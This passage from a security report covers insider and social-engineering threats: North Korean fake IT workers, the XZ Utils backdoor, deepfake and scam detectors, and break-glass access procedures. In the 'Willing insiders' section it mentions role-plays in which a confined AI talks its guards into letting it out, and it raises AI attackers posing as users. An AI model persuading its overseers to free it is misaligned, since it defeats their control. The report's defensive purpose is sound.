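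North Korea places IT workers in foreign companies to earn money for its weapons programmes. The US Treasury puts the income at nearly $800 million in 2024, according to Baker McKenzie. The Justice Department says some workers also stole export-controlled military technology, and others stole more than $900,000 in cryptocurrency from an Atlanta company. By August 2026 the fraud had spread to jobs in healthcare and sales, according to The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026).

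*Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company Material Security counted 2,429 suspected false applicants in a year. Of these, 1,100 reached at least an interview, and only 27, or one in 90, reached onboarding, when an employer makes an offer, runs background checks or sets up equipment. But applications take little effort when AI writes them, and CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker* says these workers use it to produce large numbers of CVs and to fake video and audio in interviews. Material's count leaves out the false applicants it did not recognise, who were probably the most convincing.

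Eighteen of the 27 applicants were applying to other organisations at the same time, which a single employer could not have known. The harm a false employee can do depends on what a new account can access. At one company where a suspected false applicant had reached onboarding, about 400,000 files contained Social Security numbers, and 68% of them were open to any employee or anyone with a link.

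Issuing a worker's first security key is also less secure if the worker was hired under a false identity. The worker usually has the company laptop sent to an accomplice, who keeps it in a "laptop farm" at home and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* describes one such farm in Nashville. Companies paid its workers more than $250,000, then spent more than $500,000 checking and repairing their systems. If an employer sends a security key to the same address, the accomplice can plug it in and touch it whenever the worker signs in.

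An expert quoted in ITPro's *North Korean IT workers* recommends that every new employee, without exception, appear "physically in an office" before the company formally hires them. This would stop many false hires, but not all. IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint warning from several governments, says the workers increasingly use stand-ins for interviews and even for in-person meetings. One meeting therefore doesn't prove that the person who attends will do the work. The example company could hand over the keys at that meeting, take a photograph and ask the employee to come back a month or two later. Until then, the new account should give access only to what the job needs.

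### How XZ Utils gained a second maintainer

XZ Utils is a free compression program included in many Linux systems. One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for years. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs how Collin came to share control with someone using the name Jia Tan.

Tan sent a harmless improvement in October 2021, and more followed. From April 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that this was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy, then suggested that Collin hand the project to someone else. By the end of June, Collin was describing Tan as practically a co-maintainer, and by 30 December Tan could change the code directly. Many of the email addresses used to pressure Collin have never appeared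 elsewhere, so the attacker probably invented their owners.

Tan did ordinary maintenance for another year. In February 2024, he added a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on some Linux machines without signing in. The developer Andres Freund reported it on 28 March, when it was mainly in test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used Linux systems.

No identity check would have caught this. The account really was Tan's, and Collin had chosen to trust it after seeing months of useful work, which is better evidence than most employers have when they hire someone. The Intercept (2024) notes that a co-maintainer could add code without anyone's approval, but a two-person rule would have helped less than one might expect. Tan hid the harmful code in test files that nobody could read as text, and the script that activated it was only in the download package, not in the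 public code that a reviewer would normally read. To catch it, an approver would have had to build the package independently and compare it with the published one.

Limiting what XZ could affect would have worked better. On 29 February 2024, a developer proposed a change that would have stopped some Linux systems from loading XZ's code into their remote sign-in program. The change was part of a general cleanup, but Cox thinks it would have defeated the attack.

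Collin also had no colleague to consult. The complaints seemed to come from ordinary users, who wanted him to promote the person offering to help. An AI attacker could write useful patches for hundreds of projects at once and also pose as the impatient users.

### Willing insiders

An attacker may not need a false identity. Coinbase support agents helped criminals for money, and an employee could also come to believe that helping is right. The administrator in the earlier example, who wants to send her employer's files to a supposed journalist, signs in with her own key, and a callback reaches her. Persuasion has changed what she wants, which identity checks don't measure. An early statement of this worry came from informal "AI-box" role-plays, from 2002 onwards, in which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and talked some of the people guarding it into letting it out.

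A credential holder whom an attacker has persuaded may be better than the attacker at persuading her colleagues, because they know her and she sincerely believes what she tells them. A rule that requires two approvals is therefore weaker if she can choose who gives the second one.

The limits described in earlier sections still apply to an employee who suspects her managers of a crime. She can't copy more records than her cap allows, and colleagues can cancel a change during its time lock. The company can also let her take her concern to an outside lawyer or a board member who doesn't report to those managers. That person can investigate the claim without releasing any files. This channel matters just as much if she is right, because a company that treated every accusation as manipulation would silence people who had found a real crime.

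### Fewer decisions or better-prepared people

Security specialists disagree about how to protect the decisions that remain with people. Some want to leave people as little to decide as possible. They argue that an attacker can eventually obtain anything a person can grant, because each attempt takes little effort and even careful people sometimes comply. The no-exceptions rule for hiring and Okta's strictest policy both follow this reasoning. The main weakness of this approach is that people find ways around rules that stop them from working. The few people who can still make exceptions also become more valuable targets.

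Others want to help credential holders resist persuasion through training, software that warns them during a conversation, and managers who back employees for saying no. They point out that people notice things no rule anticipated. KnowBe4's security staff, for instance, became more suspicious when the new engineer they contacted gave a poor excuse and then declined a call.

Trials of training have found small benefits at best, so a lot now depends on detection software. Townsend (2026), in *Social Engineering Detection Moves Into the Live Conversation*, says the weak evidence for training is one reason companies are adopting the software.

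Heaton (2026), in *Stop training staff to spot the fake*, cites a September 2026 survey by the research company Gartner, in which 41% of 297 security leaders had seen at least one incident with fake audio on a staff call in the past year. Gartner advises making checks a normal part of any important request instead of teaching staff to recognise fakes. Heaton goes further and argues that no product can reliably detect that the face on an employee's screen is fake.

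### How well live detection works

Detectors for synthetic voices have improved quickly. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reports results from Podonos, an independent leaderboard that uses 4,524 short clips, half of them real. The top-ranked model's error rate fell from 1.95% in May to 0.07% in October. The two winning models, which made three mistakes each, belong to Neural Defend, the authors' employer. The company ran the models itself and sent their answers to Podonos for marking.

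Other commercial products did far worse. One missed 30.5% of the fakes, and another flagged 53.7% of real speech as fake. A buyer therefore can't judge a product by the best one's results.

The Podonos clips are also clean studio recordings. Podonos has released versions that imitate phone calls, but no results for them yet. *SENTRY* (2026) reports that its detector for live calls had an equal error rate of 1.25% on high-quality audio and 5.05% on phone-quality audio, though the two tests also used different speakers and voice generators. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real speech flagged as fake.

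Detectors of fake audio can be much less accurate on unfamiliar recordings. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) cites a detector whose error rate was 0.03% on one set of recordings and 31.94% on another. In *AUDDT* (2025), a detector flagged 82% of real recordings as fake after software cleaned up the sound, which many meeting programs do automatically. The same detector was right only 8.7% of the time in a test with replayed audio. An attacker can also buy a detector and practise evading it.

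A voice detector cannot tell whether a caller is lying. The man who called Odido used his own voice, so even a perfect detector would have raised no alarm. Other software looks for signs of fraud in what people say. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 300 scripted chats about renting a home, 240 of them scams. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, stepped in during 96.3% of the scams and 1.7% of the honest chats. The worst never stepped in. Llama 3.1 8B stepped in more often during honest chats (31.7%) than during scams (24.2%).

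The models had the most trouble when the contact might be a real person but had no right to the property. At a company, the equivalent would be a genuine colleague asking for something outside their job. The scammers also could not change their story after a warning, because their messages were fixed in advance.

Even a low rate of false alarms causes trouble when attacks are rare. The table assumes that one conversation in 1,000 is an attack and that each detector performs as well as it did in its test.

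| Detector and test | Attacks missed | Honest conversations flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on Podonos, studio clips | 0.0% | 0.1% | 50% |
| SENTRY, phone-quality audio | 5.05% | 5.05% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, rental chats | 3.7% | 1.7% | 5% |
| GPT-4o, rental chats | 44.6% | 20.0% | 0.3% |

If 98% of alarms are false, staff will soon ignore them, and a caller can blame an alarm on a bad line. It is better for an alarm to automatically put the caller's request on hold, so that staff don't have to act on it themselves. A false alarm then causes a short delay. Used this way, live detection makes attacks by phone harder and may be worth buying for a help desk, but it doesn't justify dropping any other check.

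### Rules for making an exception

A company can combine the two approaches by removing most decisions and giving people better conditions for making the rest. Four rules seem most useful.

The person deciding should do so away from the conversation, from a written request and after a delay. Writing can favour AI, which lost its lead over expert debaters only when researchers held it to roughly human speed and length, so the request should be a form with fixed fields and a limit of perhaps 150 words. The delay can be a day for a new key and a week for a permanent change to a rule. People should use that time to check the facts, because a mistaken belief may last for months and waiting alone may not correct it.

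Someone who has not spoken to the requester should make the decision. The system should choose that person, and the requester should not be able to contact them about it.

Third, refusing should carry no penalty. Suppose wrongly granting an exception costs £500,000 and wrongly refusing one costs £500. Refusing then costs less on average whenever the chance that the request is false is above about 0.1%. But agents may face a complaint the same afternoon if they refuse a director, and may never find out if they help an attacker. Managers can correct this by thanking people for careful refusals, including mistaken ones.

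Someone should review every exception, and each one should have an end date. If a company grants four a week and they never expire, 208 will be open after a year. If each lasts two weeks, about eight will be open at any time, which is few enough for one person to check.

| Rule | Evidence | What rests on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Decide from a short written request, after a delay | Experiments on political persuasion, in which limits on speed and length removed AI's lead | That the same limits help with requests for access, and that a delay exposes false ones |
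| Let someone decide who has not spoken to the requester | The New York investment bank whose back office stopped a payment that an employee had authorised | That this works in general, since one case cannot show how often it fails |
| Make refusal free of penalty | None from a trial. The pressure on Collin shows the problem but does not test the remedy | Nearly all of it |
| Review every exception | KnowBe4's quick response, which shows the value of watching new accounts | That reviewing exceptions has a similar benefit |

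A company could test the third rule fairly cheaply by promising half its help-desk agents that nobody will penalise them for refusing a request, then comparing how the two halves handle simulated calls. A company with only twelve agents would need to pool its results with those of other companies.

### Opening a break-glass account

A break-glass account is the hardest exception to design because it has to work when other controls have failed. Microsoft recommends exempting it from rules that restrict other sign-ins, since one of those rules may have caused the emergency. As a result, the account with the widest powers has the fewest automatic checks.

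Microsoft advises organisations to have at least two such accounts and to keep their credentials in fireproof safes in separate places. Each should use a different sign-in method from the administrators' normal accounts, so that one fault can't disable both. The example company could use a different make of security key. It could also let three people open each safe and tell only three others the key's PIN, so that nobody can use the account alone.

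Smaller groups are safer. If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of persuading each person, the chance of persuading at least one person in each of the two groups is 2% with groups of three and 7% with groups of six. If each person is independently reachable 90% of the time, both groups of three would still have someone available 99.8% of the time.

Suppose that at 02:10 on a Sunday, a faulty update makes the sign-on service reject every administrator's key.

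1. **Request, 02:20.** The administrator on call fills in a short form on a messaging service that the company keeps for outages. She states what has failed, what she has tried, the exact change she wants and how long it should take.
2. **Check, 02:30.** The duty manager, who has not spoken to her, asks an administrator in another office to sign in and learns that it fails there too. He then calls the supplier of the sign-on service on the number in the contract, and the supplier confirms the fault.
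3. **Decision, 02:45.** He approves one action, which is to reverse the update. He calls a person who can open the safe and a person who knows the PIN, using recorded numbers.
4. **Opening, 03:40.** They meet at the safe, check that the seal on the key's bag is unbroken and sign the log.
5. **Use, 03:50.** They sign in on a computer reserved for emergencies, which sends an alert to the security team and all forty administrators. One reads out the approved steps while the other types. Nobody else is on the phone, and any further change needs a new request.
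6. **Closing, 04:20.** Once an ordinary administrator can sign in, they sign out, set a new PIN and seal the key in a new bag.
7. **Review, by Tuesday.** Someone who took no part compares the account's logs with the form and looks for any new user, key, app or rule that the form does not mention.

This takes a little over two hours, including nearly an hour for the two people to reach the safe. An organisation that can't wait that long, such as a hospital, could keep the two people on site.

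An attacker might cause the outage, then pose as the supplier and phone with a solution. The manager's own call to the supplier and the ban on phone calls during step 5 are meant to prevent this. The two-person split is also an addition to Microsoft's advice, intended to counter a persuasive attacker.

Microsoft recommends a drill of the emergency access account at least every 90 days and after changes in IT staff, to confirm that the account works and the alert arrives. It also recommends changing the safe's combination when someone who knows it leaves. Microsoft advises telling the security team before each drill, but an attacker could also claim that a real alert is only a drill. The team should therefore accept only drills already in its own calendar and treat every other alert as real.

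The reviewer has to decide whether each use was a drill, a real emergency or misuse. After a real emergency, the reviewer should ask whether a change to the normal rules would make the account unnecessary next time. Here, the company could install each update for two administrators a day before the other 38, so that a faulty update would lock out only two people.
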